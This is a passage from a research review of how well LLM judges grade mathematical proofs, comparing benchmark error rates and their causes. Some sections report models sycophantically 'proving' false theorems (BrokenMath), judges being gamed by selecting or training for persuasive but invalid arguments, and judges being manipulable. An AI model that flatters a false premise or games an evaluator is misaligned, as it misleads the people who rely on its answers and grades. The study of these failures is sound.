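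Combining the judges changed the balance between the two kinds of error. Passing a proof only if all three judges accepted it gave a false acceptance rate of about 7% and a false rejection rate of 22%. A majority vote gave rates of about 16% and 9%, respectively.

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) also reports strong results for a judge with a reference solution. Olympiad medallists checked 50 proofs without seeing the judge's marks. For 48 of them, the medallists and the judge agreed on whether the proof solved the problem. In all 20 cases where the marks differed, the judge's was lower. However, the sample contained only proofs that the judge had given 0 marks or at least 5, so it left out those with intermediate marks, which may be the hardest to classify.

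### Why the results differ

The results below are converted to the same measures to make them easier to compare. Rates that the researchers do not give directly are calculated from their published figures.

| Test | Judge | Agreement | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEDBench, original rubric | GPT-5.2 Pro | 82% | 38% | 9% | 77% |
| QEDBench, original rubric | Llama 4 Maverick | 74% | 75% | 2% | 61% |
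| IMO-GradingBench with reference | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | 10% | 19% | 86% |
| IMO-GradingBench with reference | gpt-oss-120B | 84% | 18% | 11% | 85% |
| IMO-GradingBench with reference | Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 28% | 5% | 84% |
| ProofBench with reference | gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 11% | 14% | 88% |
| ProofBench with reference | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88% | 5% | 39% | 78% |

The judges seem to differ so much in quality partly because the headline figures of 38% false acceptance, 54% accuracy and 0.96 correlation measure different things. In simple agreement, GPT-5.2 Pro on QEDBench is close to the cheap judges on IMO-GradingBench. They still differ by about eight points in balanced accuracy, even though GPT-5.2 Pro is much more expensive.

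The pass marks are unlikely to explain this difference, since 6 out of 7 and 0.9 out of 1 both allow a minor flaw. The proofs just below the pass mark probably matter more. Of the 45 proofs that Grayzel's three judges all wrongly passed, 32 had received 4 or 5 marks from the experts. If each of the four grades in IMO-GradingBench has the same number of solutions, about 160 solutions had 4 or 5 marks. All three judges would then have passed about a fifth of these, but fewer than 3% of the proofs with lower marks. The judges also could not give 4 or 5 marks themselves, so they had to choose between 1 and 6 for these proofs.

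QEDBench seems to contain many near misses. Its average scores imply that the failed proofs earned a mean of between 0.37 and 0.58 out of 1, and Gonzalez and colleagues note that proofs in analysis often scored 0.75. Luong and colleagues say that Olympiad graders, by contrast, usually give either 0 to 2 marks or 5 to 7. A judge can therefore have a high false acceptance rate on QEDBench without accepting proofs that are obviously wrong.

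The reference solution probably helps too. Grayzel points out that Naik and colleagues, who gave judges no reference, found cheap judges about 10 points less accurate than leading ones. This gap disappeared when judges had a reference, probably because the reference supplies some of the mathematics they would otherwise have to do. The rubric seems less important, since QEDBench's judges had a detailed one for each problem and still accepted many flawed proofs.

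The judges also differed in how much they could reason. In an exploratory sample, gpt-oss-120B's agreement with the experts rose from 72% with minimal reasoning to 84% with the highest setting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well with a quarter of the reasoning. QEDBench required judges to reply with only a score, so models that do not reason before replying could not check the proof first. This may have hurt Llama 4 Maverick in particular. It isn't the whole explanation, because judges that were allowed to write an analysis often identified serious flaws and still gave a passing or overly generous score.

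The effect of the level of the mathematics is harder to isolate, because QEDBench and IMO-GradingBench differ in many other ways. *GTBench* (2026), a test on graph theory, offers some evidence that judges can do well outside olympiad problems. Its LLM judge passed 82% of GPT-5's answers, and the experts passed 81%. Similar totals can hide disagreements about individual answers, though, and the judge was too lenient with a weaker model, passing 9% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers in a setting where the experts passed none.

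### Real students' exam answers

Most tests of judges use solutions written by models. *RealMath-Eval* instead uses 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems on trigonometry, sequences, derivatives and conic sections. The researchers scanned the handwritten answers, translated them into English and removed those with serious scanning errors. Four judges then marked each answer using a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric. For comparison, seven small models wrote another 224 answers to the same problems in the style of students, and experts marked those as well.

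| Judge | Exact match, students | Exact match, models | Off by two marks or more, students | Off by two marks or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, the two human marks were identical in 82% of cases and never differed by two marks or more. An ambiguous rubric alone therefore can't explain the judges' errors. Lack of mathematical ability is also an unlikely cause, because models of this generation solve high-school problems almost perfectly.

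Gemini 3 Pro and the experts differed by at least two marks on 64 answers. In 26 of them (41%), the difference was over how many marks to deduct for an error. In 20 (31%), the judge was too lenient about a logical gap, such as an incomplete set of cases. The other 18 (28%) involved missing steps or unusual presentation. None of the disagreements came from a failure to recognise a valid alternative method.

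At the start of a trigonometry problem, one student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. The expert gave 2 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake but gave 11, because it credited later work that followed correctly from the wrong function. Another student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before treating it as geometric, then left out a term when adding a series. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned both problems and gave 10 marks, while the expert gave 5.

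In both cases, the judge found the errors but differed from the experts on how many marks to deduct. Many examiners also give credit for correct work after a mistake, so a different marking policy could have made the judge look better. Only the 20 disagreements about logical gaps clearly fit the complaint that judges miss faulty reasoning.

Changing the instructions did not help much. When Gemini 3 Pro was told to verify the solution before marking it, the share of its marks that were off by two or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus stayed below 40% exact agreement even when they were shown two marked answers to the same problem.

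### Whether students' reasoning is harder to predict

The researchers suggest that judges do worse on students' answers because the reasoning is less familiar to them. To test this, they measured how well a small model, Qwen3-8B, could predict each next step. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The researchers recorded the highest probability that the model assigned to any token in the step that the writer actually wrote:

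predictability = highest value of *P*(token | solution so far), over all tokens in the next step

The parts of solutions that lost marks averaged 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. The measure is unusual because it counts a token even if it appears late in the step. But the researchers found the same pattern with two other models, and with perplexity, a standard measure that uses the probability of every token in order.

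Untidy writing doesn't seem to be the reason. When the researchers rewrote students' steps in a standard style, the average fell further, to 0.06. They also rewrote 72 answers that Gemini 3 Pro had marked badly, and 89% of its new marks were still off by at least two.

Students' mistakes were also more varied than the models'. This is probably partly because seven models produced the 16 answers to each problem, so some answers came from the same model and could easily contain the same mistake. Excluding the answers by Qwen models narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

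These results make it plausible that the judges make errors because the reasoning is unfamiliar. But they compare students and models only as groups, which may differ in other ways. A stronger test would check whether judges make larger errors on the individual answers that are hardest to predict.

### How far experts agree

All these error rates are calculated by taking the experts' grades as correct, although experts often disagree about exact marks. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, produced a set of 48 solutions by inserting errors into solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts gave the same mark out of 7 to 58% of these solutions and were within one mark on 85%. Their marks still had a correlation of 0.89, higher than any of the 20 models achieved as a judge. On graph theory proofs, *GTBench* reports kappas of 0.61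 to 0.68 between human graders, about the same as those between Grayzel's judges and the experts.

Some expert comments in QEDBench show how much scores depend on the individual grader. One expert called a solution wrong because a published result indicated that its construction was impossible, but still gave it 0.75. Another gave 0.5 to an answer that "should not be considered a proof", because the problem was so hard. In an algorithms problem, several proofs got only 0.25 for assuming that the graph was finite, which other graders might have accepted. Some comments were about style, including a complaint about putting the conclusion in a box.

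The rubrics also leave room for interpretation. In the graph problem, one assumption applied only to sets containing exactly half the vertices. A proof that applied it to a larger set without justification got 0.9 and passed if the writer seemed to understand the restriction, but got 0.75 and failed otherwise.

To check whether the experts or the judges were right, Grayzel had GPT-5.5 grade 40 of the disputed solutions. On these, the three cheap judges had either all passed a proof that the expert failed or did not agree on one that the expert passed. GPT-5.5 agreed with the expert in 22 cases and with the judges in 18. Many cases depended on a convention, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. GPT-5.5 is itself an LLM judge, so its verdicts cannot establish who was right, but they suggest that many of the disputed proofs were borderline.

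Mistakes by experts probably don't explain most of the false acceptances in QEDBench. Even if one in ten of the proofs the experts failed was actually sound, and GPT-5.2 Pro accepted these as often as other sound proofs, its false acceptance rate on the truly flawed proofs would still be about 32%, instead of 38%.

### Newer judges

The newest of the leading judges in these comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from the first half of 2026, and developers have since released the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 generations. Today's best judges may therefore have lower error rates than those published.

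There is some evidence that newer models grade proofs better. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared two versions of Gemini on 90 proofs that people had graded. Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks correlated at 0.77 with the human marks, compared with 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older version gave 0.34 marks more on average, partly because it gave partial credit to work that the newer one scored at zero. The human marks were closer to the newer version's. Theron's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ProcessBench is more recent, but it used easier problems and required the model to find a wrong step, not grade a whole proof.

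As judges improve, disagreement between experts will make further progress harder to measure. Ospanov and colleagues cite a figure of about 90% for agreement between competition graders on whether a solution is right or wrong. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes that the graders made equally often, each grader would be wrong about 5% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with a single grader on only about 95% of solutions. Grayzel's best combination of cheap judges reached 88% on IMO-GradingBench, so a judge that scored more than about seven points higher there might be reproducing the graders' mistakes.

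## False statements and solutions written to mislead

Most of the flawed solutions described so far were honest attempts to prove something true. A judge may also be given a "proof" of a false statement, which must contain an error however careful it looks, or a solution written to look correct whether or not it is. There is little direct evidence on how judges handle these cases. The evidence on false statements comes from a few QEDBench problems and larger tests of a related task, while the evidence on misleading solutions is mostly indirect.

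### Why these cases are harder

A grader who reads "Prove that..." normally assumes that the statement is true and checks only the argument for it. An honest mistake often produces an unexpected result, such as a wrong total, which prompts the grader to recheck the argument, but the mistake in a proof of a false statement produces the conclusion the task asks for. A reference solution can't help, because it would also be wrong.

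Proofs of false statements are in one respect easier to judge, since a single counterexample refutes all of them. Suppose the task is to prove that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every positive whole number *n*. The formula gives primes up to *n* = 39, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A judge that tries 40 can reject any proof without finding the wrong step. But it first has to question the statement, and the grading prompt may not include an instruction to do so.

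A solution written to mislead has its flaw where a checker is least likely to notice it, though the statement being proved may be true. Solutions with hard-to-notice flaws can also arise unintentionally. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong solutions, and a program writes ten wrong solutions to a problem and submits the one the judge rates highest. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one solution passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Training can have a similar effect. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that rewarding models for plausible but invalid arguments reinforces persuasive writing over correct reasoning. A false acceptance rate measured on ordinary mistakes may therefore underestimate how often a judge accepts wrong solutions that it has helped to select.

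### A false claim about spanning trees

One QEDBench problem concerns networks of points joined by edges, each with a weight. A minimum spanning tree connects all the points, without loops, at the lowest total weight. The problem asked for a proof that a network has only one such tree if and only if two conditions hold:

1. However the points are split into two groups, one edge between the groups is lighter than all the others.
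2. Every loop has one edge that is heavier than all the others.

The conditions guarantee a single minimum spanning tree, but a network can have a single such tree without meeting them. GPT-5 Pro's counterexample was a triangle with edges of weight 1, 1 and 2. Its only minimum spanning tree consists of the two lighter edges. Separating the point where they meet from the other two points leaves two equally light edges between the groups, so condition 1 fails.

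GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 each gave this answer 0.75, below the pass mark of 0.9. They accepted the counterexample but deducted marks, at least partly because the answer did not prove the equivalence as stated. Gonzalez and colleagues present this as judges penalizing a truthful answer.

The human expert, however, gave the same answer only 0.25. After refuting the original claim, GPT-5 Pro had claimed to prove that condition 2 alone is equivalent to having a single minimum spanning tree, which the expert recognised as false. One counterexample is a triangle whose edges all weigh 2, with each corner joined to a fourth point by an edge of weight 1. Its only minimum spanning tree consists of the three lighter edges, but the triangle is a loop with three equally heavy edges.

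All four judges endorsed this second false theorem, although GPT-5.2 Pro and Grok 4 identified a wrong step in its proof, the assumption that the tree leaves out exactly one edge of each loop. In the example above, the tree leaves out all three edges of the triangle. GPT-5.2 Pro judged the argument repairable, which is impossible because the theorem is false. The case is therefore better evidence that judges accept false statements than that they mark down true ones.

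Gemini 3 Pro, as a solver, refuted the original claim with three points in a line, joined by two edges of equal weight. This graph has only one spanning tree, but separating the middle point from the ends leaves two equally light edges between the groups. Claude Opus 4.5, as a judge, described the example accurately but judged it flawed on the grounds that condition 1 was necessary. DeepSeek-V3 also rejected it.

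Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to prove the original claim. The expert gave its proof 0, while the judges gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. Those are still failing scores, but some of the judges' comments describe the impossible direction as correct. The judges were also inconsistent in recognising the false premise. In one verdict on a proof by OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Gemini 3 Pro identified the claim as false and gave a counterexample. In another verdict on the same solver's work, it criticised one step without mentioning that the claim was false, and gave a higher score.

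### A false claim in algebra

In another QEDBench problem, judges passed proofs of a false statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 based its proof on the claim that *K*[*x*, *y*], the set of polynomials in *x* and *y*, is a principal ideal domain. An ideal is a set of polynomials closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial, and in a principal ideal domain every ideal consists of the multiples of a single member. The claim is false because the polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that contains both *x* and *y*, and only constants divide both.

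The expert gave this proof 0. An answer by o3-deep-research got 0.25 because the expert judged that it did all the work needed to disprove the statement but still asserted that the statement was true. Gonzalez and colleagues report that nearly every judge gave 0.9 to proofs of the false statement. GPT-5.2 Pro called one of them mathematically sound. Trusting the problem statement can't fully excuse these verdicts, since a judge could have rejected DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof solely for its false claim about *K*[*x*, *y*].

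A third problem was to construct a symmetric Venn diagram from identical convex polygons, which Gonzalez and colleagues say is impossible with six or more polygons. Llama 4 Maverick gave a supposed construction a score of 0.9. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the construction impossible but still gave it half marks.

Experts can also give low scores to solutions that dispute the problem. On another algebra problem, one expert gave GPT-5 Pro's solution a 0 and commented that it "states the claim is false". Three other answers got 0 with the comment "Problem with the problem statement". The comments don't establish whether the claim was false, but they suggest that graders need an explicit rule for faulty problems. Gonzalez and colleagues chose these cases from 272 problems to illustrate how judges fail, so the cases show that such failures happen but not how often.

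### Asking models to prove false theorems

Larger tests ask a model to prove a false statement and record whether it complies. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) started with more than 600 competition problems from 2025. GPT-5-mini used the original solutions to turn the problems into plausible but false theorems, which an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined or discarded. One problem originally asked for a proof that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asked for a proof that it has none. The final set has 504 problems, 321 of which are proof problems.

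Petrov and colleagues call an answer sycophantic if it tries to prove a false statement without noticing the flaw. GPT-5 did this least often, in 29.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. An LLM judge classified the answers and agreed with human labels 95% of the time on a sample of 250. But this judge saw the original problem alongside the false one, so it didn't have to find the flaw itself.

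Models were usually more likely to go along with a false theorem when the original problem was too hard for them. On the proof problems, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers in 21.5% of cases where it had solved the original and 47.7% where it had not. A small LLM judge decided which originals it had solved, so the split is approximate. Telling models to check the statement first helped, and lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of sycophantic answers by 34.1 percentage points. In some of the failures, therefore, the model could have recognized that the statement was false but did not question it.

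MathArena, an evaluation platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the INSAIT institute in Sofia, has a similar test based on new research, called BrokenArXiv. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a version with 87 statements drawn from papers published between February and April 2026. A language model alters a result from each paper's abstract, for example by reversing an implication, so that the new statement must be false if the original is true. The tested model succeeds if it identifies the statement as false or says that it can't prove it. As of May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%.

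These scores do not measure how well the models judge proofs. The prompt asks for a proof, so a model may supply one without seriously considering whether the statement is true, while a judge's task is to look for errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* also tested three of the same models as graders of proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where the problem statements are true. The table shows the total marks each grader gave to the three models' proofs, as a percentage of the maximum.

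| Grader | Grader's own BrokenArXiv score | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | – | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.4 failed most of BrokenArXiv, yet the total marks it gave almost exactly matched the human reviewers' totals. The competition had only six problems, and the reviewers could read the models' explanations, so their marks were not fully independent. Still, a model can accept many false theorems when asked to prove them and also grade proofs of true ones well. The table doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would grade someone else's proof of a false theorem.

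One experiment by Petrov and colleagues comes closer to this. Two Qwen models each wrote four answers to every altered problem, then judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. Choosing the winner reduced Qwen3-4B's sycophancy rate by only 5.4 points, from 55.6%. A perfect judge would have reduced it by roughly 12 points, because at least one of the four answers was often not sycophantic. The model judged somewhat better than chance, but in many cases it preferred a proof of the false theorem to a more truthful answer. The larger Qwen3-235B also fell well short of a perfect judge. Both models are weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

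Another weakness of tests made up entirely of false statements is that a model that refuses to prove anything gets a perfect score. *Euston* (2026), a study of training models not to go along with false theorems, pairs 200 false statements with 200 true ones from the same papers, so refusing every request scores 50%. A test of judges on false theorems would need a similar balance.

### Convincing wrong solutions

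Researchers could measure how much harder misleading solutions are to catch by giving a judge two kinds of wrong solutions to the same problems, ordinary ones and ones written to persuade, and comparing how often it accepts each kind. The results below only partly make this comparison.

In Li, Liu and colleagues' experiment with inserted errors, judges did worse on the pairs that a model had rewritten to make the errors subtler. This is only roughly comparable to judging solutions written to mislead, because the texts were short explanations, not full proofs, and a subtle error is not quite the same as a persuasive argument.

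*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes how sound steps can hide a false central claim. The researchers examined 50 solutions on which ProofGrader, a judge based on o3, had differed from experts by at least two marks in repeated runs. One solution had several correct manipulations but rewrote a key condition wrongly, and so claimed that a range of values always satisfied the constraint. In other cases, ProofGrader gave partial credit because it treated a false general claim as a missing justification, although the whole method depended on that claim. ProofGrader was not lenient overall, since it marked 10.8% of solutions more than one mark too high and 12.2% more than one mark too low. The models that wrote the solutions were trying to solve the problems, so the study does not measure the effect of deliberate deception.

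Polish is also a poor sign that an argument has been checked. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work on one economics problem in three ways: alone in a single pass, with a second model trying to refute it, and as a team of agents with a reviewer. The single pass produced the most finished-looking document but had no numerical check. The team's output looked the roughest because the team marked the steps it had not proved. The polished document's appearance therefore didn't show how little it had been checked. The comparison doesn't establish that this document was the least correct, because it covered only one problem and the mathematics wasn't independently checked.

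Gonzalez and colleagues also cite research showing that people can deliberately manipulate LLM judges into accepting wrong answers.

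## Explanations for the missed errors, and the tests of each

There are four common explanations for why LLM judges miss errors in reasoning: they respond to style and to the writer's general ability, they can't check what they can't solve, they lean towards acceptance, or they follow a solution instead of checking it independently. More than one may be true, but each predicts something different. If style is responsible, rewording an answer should change the verdict. If the judge's own ability is responsible, a correct reference solution should help most on problems the judge can't solve. A judge that leans towards acceptance should wrongly accept more often than it wrongly rejects. A judge that follows the solution should miss errors it would not make when solving the problem alone.

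### Style and the writer's general ability

Stephan and colleagues tested whether judges favour answers from stronger models. Eight open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K, 1,516 of the harder problems in MATH and 254 multiple-choice questions from AQUA-RAT. The same models then judged the answers in pairs, without a reference answer. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to decide whether both answers were right, both were wrong, or only one was right, and which one.

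The table shows how many problems five of the models solved and how often they gave the right verdict. With four possible verdicts, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Judge | GSM8K: solved | GSM8K: right verdict, all pairs | GSM8K: right verdict, one answer right | MATH: solved | MATH: right verdict, all pairs | MATH: right verdict, one answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 90% | 78% | 47% | 61% | 72% |
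| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 85% | 64% | 74% | 58% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93% | 89% | 77% | 64% | 62% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86% | 82% | 52% | 39% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38% | 64% | 28% | 7% | 50% | 23% |

The four largest judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both answers were right. They did worst when both were wrong.

When only one answer was right, the judge's verdict depended heavily on which model had written the right answer. On MATH, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict 95% of the time when Qwen 2.5 14B was right and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B was wrong, but only 14.5% of the time when Gemma 2 2B was right and Llama's own answer was wrong. Across all pairs of writers, the difference in ability accounted for more than 78% of the variation in a judge's accuracy on these cases.

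Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly and so mislead the judge. But a judge may also agree with a strong model's wrong answer because it makes the same mistake, which is especially likely when the judge wrote that answer. Cases where a weak model beats a strong one are also unusual. Llama's 95% comes from 1,655 verdicts and its 14.5% from only 62. In these cases, the problem may be ambiguous, the answer key may be wrong, or the weak model may have been lucky. A better test, which the researchers did not run, would be to rewrite the weak model's correct answer in the strong model's style and see whether the verdict changed.

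Favouring the stronger writer does little harm when ranking models. All the larger judges consistently picked the better of two models, and the smaller ones did so for over 90% of pairs. It is a bigger problem when trying to find the right answer to a particular question. On average, the answers that Llama 3.1 70B chose were right only 0.3 percentage points more often than those of the better model in the pair. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the gain was 0.9 points. Having the judge answer the question itself and taking a majority vote over the three answers worked at least as well on average.

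Stephan and colleagues also tried to predict the verdicts from simple linguistic features. They trained two standard classifiers on either the words in the two answers or the sequence of parts of speech. The classifiers predicted about 70% to 75% of the larger judges' verdicts, and the researchers conclude that LLMs largely judge independently of the reasoning.

That conclusion is too strong, because between 50% and 55% of each judge's verdicts were "both correct". A classifier that always predicted this verdict would be right about half the time, so the linguistic features added only 19 to 26 percentage points. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with style. The words in an answer indicate what kind of problem it addresses, and on an easy problem both answers are usually right, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from these features. The analysis also needed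 to test how well the same features predict the *correct* verdict.

Changing the style of an answer without changing its content is a more direct test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to answers in LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. Its measure of the padding's effect was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Style therefore influences judges, but it influences stronger ones much less. In university mathematics, Gonzalez and colleagues report that judges such as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes reward persuasive writing even when the logic is unsound. They based this on a comparison of the judges' scores with experts' scores, which does not isolate the effect of style.

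If judges paid attention mainly to style, we might also expect them to assess it well. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the SummEval summaries. The top judges' correlations with human ratings were 0.53 to 0.62 for coherence but only 0.36 to 0.42 for fluency. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since human raters often disagree about fluency and a judge can be swayed by a quality that it assesses inaccurately.

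### Problems that the judge cannot solve

A judge that can't solve a problem may not notice that someone else's solution is wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having the same models answer questions and judge answers to them. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, many of which required calculation, and provided full solutions. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers without a clear verdict.

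Five of the models then acted as judges. They could reason step by step, and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts. Each pair in the pairwise test had one right answer and one wrong answer. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, separately for questions each judge had answered correctly itself and those it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Judge's answer as reference | Human-written reference |
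|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly. This alone does not prove that the judge's ability was the cause, since wrong answers to hard questions may be more plausible. The results with references are stronger evidence that it was. Giving GPT-4o a correct solution raised its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it could not answer, but only from 0.78 to 0.92 on those it could. If the wrong answers had been hard to recognise even for someone who knew the solution, the reference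 would not have closed most of the gap. The large effect of references in the FBI study is also consistent with ability being the cause.

References help only if they are correct. The researchers edited some human-written solutions to reach a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa was 0.21 with these altered references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference for an unrelated question. Judges usually followed a wrong reference, though they occasionally overruled it. References that GPT-4o had written and people had verified worked nearly as well as human-written ones, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.69.

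Unverified references are common. MT-Bench supplies 40 GPT-4 solutions as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of them were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

A judge that makes a mistake when answering a question is likely to accept the same mistake in an answer it grades. This may help explain why the judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers. The difference was especially large when they had no reference answer or used their own answer as the reference.

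Inability to solve the problem can't be the whole explanation. Qwen 2.5 72B solved 95% of the GSM8K problems in Stephan and colleagues' experiment, but when only one of two answers was right, it gave the right verdict 64% of the time. Qwen 2.5 14B solved slightly fewer problems and gave the right verdict 77% of the time. On MATH, Llama 3.1 70B solved far fewer problems than Qwen 2.5 72B but was slightly better at judging them. Problems on which two models disagree are harder than average, so the overall solving rates overstate how many of these problems the judges could solve, but that doesn't explain why the weaker solver was sometimes the better judge.

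*RealMath-Eval* is a clearer counterexample, because its judges could solve high-school problems almost perfectly but often gave marks that differed from the experts'. GPT-4's mistake over the price of the books is another counterexample, since GPT-4 found the correct total when it worked alone.

A judge can sometimes assess an answer without being able to solve the problem, for instance by finding a counterexample or noticing an arithmetic slip. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B judged answers better than chance even on the questions they had answered incorrectly.

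A judge's limits matter most when it assesses a model as good as itself. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examines methods that use a few human labels to correct the bias in many LLM verdicts. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers are in this situation when they use an existing model to assess a better new one.

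### A tendency to accept

Jain and colleagues found that most LLM judges of programming feedback accepted more than 96% of valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones, a pattern they call "agreeableness bias". To assess a comment on a student's program, a judge had to understand the assignment, what the student was trying to do and what the code did. Of the 453 comments that experts considered invalid, 362 made incorrect suggestions and 91 referred to code that was not in the program. The task requires reasoning, but it isn't mathematics, and they leave open whether the result applies to other subjects.

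These two rates are compatible with different underlying problems. A judge may be able to tell valid comments from invalid ones but set its standard too low, or it may be unable to tell them apart and accept by default. *Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a simple model of leniency. Suppose that a judge applies the criteria correctly with probability *c*, and otherwise guesses, accepting with probability *g*. Then:

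share of valid answers accepted = *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*

share of invalid answers rejected = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)

Adding the two equations gives *c* as the sum of the two shares minus 1, which is Youden's J. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of valid comments and rejected 25% of invalid ones would have a *c* of 0.21 and a *g* of about 0.95, meaning it would properly assess about a fifth of the comments and accept nearly all the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 83.8% and rejected 53.5%, would have a *c* of 0.37 and a *g* of 0.74. In *Judging the Judges*' terms, it would properly assess a larger share of the comments and accept a smaller share of the rest.

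Suppose instead that a judge implicitly scores every comment and accepts those above some threshold, and that the scores of valid and invalid comments follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves then measures how well the judge can tell valid comments from invalid ones. That distance is about 1.1 standard deviations for both the typical judge and Gemini, so Gemini would differ only in having a higher threshold. The acceptance and rejection rates alone therefore can't show whether a judge is careless or merely lenient.

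If each of the 14 judges had rejected a random quarter of the invalid comments, only about 4% of the comments would have received rejections from at least half the judges. Majority voting actually rejected 19.2%, so the judges tended to reject the same comments. This suggests that some errors were obvious to most judges and others to hardly any.

Discarding a comment when at least four of the 14 judges rejected it raised the share of invalid comments caught to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. If the only problem had been that each judge was slightly too lenient, this rule should have caught more of the invalid comments.

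Laddha and colleagues found a weaker tendency to accept answers in small judges that were given a reference answer. The judges assessed two other models' answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and a program determined which answers were correct. Between 60% and 65% of the top three judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. Wrong answers were probably less common than right ones, so the gap between the judges' error rates on wrong and right answers is probably larger than this suggests. The best judge, Phi-4, misjudged about 10% of the answers. If a fifth of the answers were wrong, it would have accepted about a third of the wrong ones and rejected about 5% of the right ones.

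Some of the judges' apparent errors may have been the program's. When it couldn't find the final answer in a response, it marked the response wrong, which counted against any judge that had correctly accepted the answer. The results on multiple-choice questions make this explanation plausible. The top three judges all scored about 88% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and 79% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, even though they only had to check the answer against the correct option. Three different models are unlikely to fail so similarly at such a simple comparison. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program may misclassify a small fraction of answers.

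They also tested directly whether instructions affect judges' leniency. A prompt that encouraged partial credit reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 87% to 77%, because the model began accepting wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The same prompt hardly affected Qwen3-14B. With long reasoning, a strict prompt reduced the accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 88% to 76%, because the model rejected more correct answers. A judge's leniency therefore depends partly on its instructions, and some judges are much easier to influence than others.

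Judges lean towards acceptance in many experiments, but a general tendency to accept also doesn't explain why the same judge is lenient in one experiment and harsh in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost half of the sound solutions in *FindTheFlaws*, and GPT-5.5 often objected to a sound step before reaching the first wrong one in *LSR-Ben*.

### Following the solution instead of checking it

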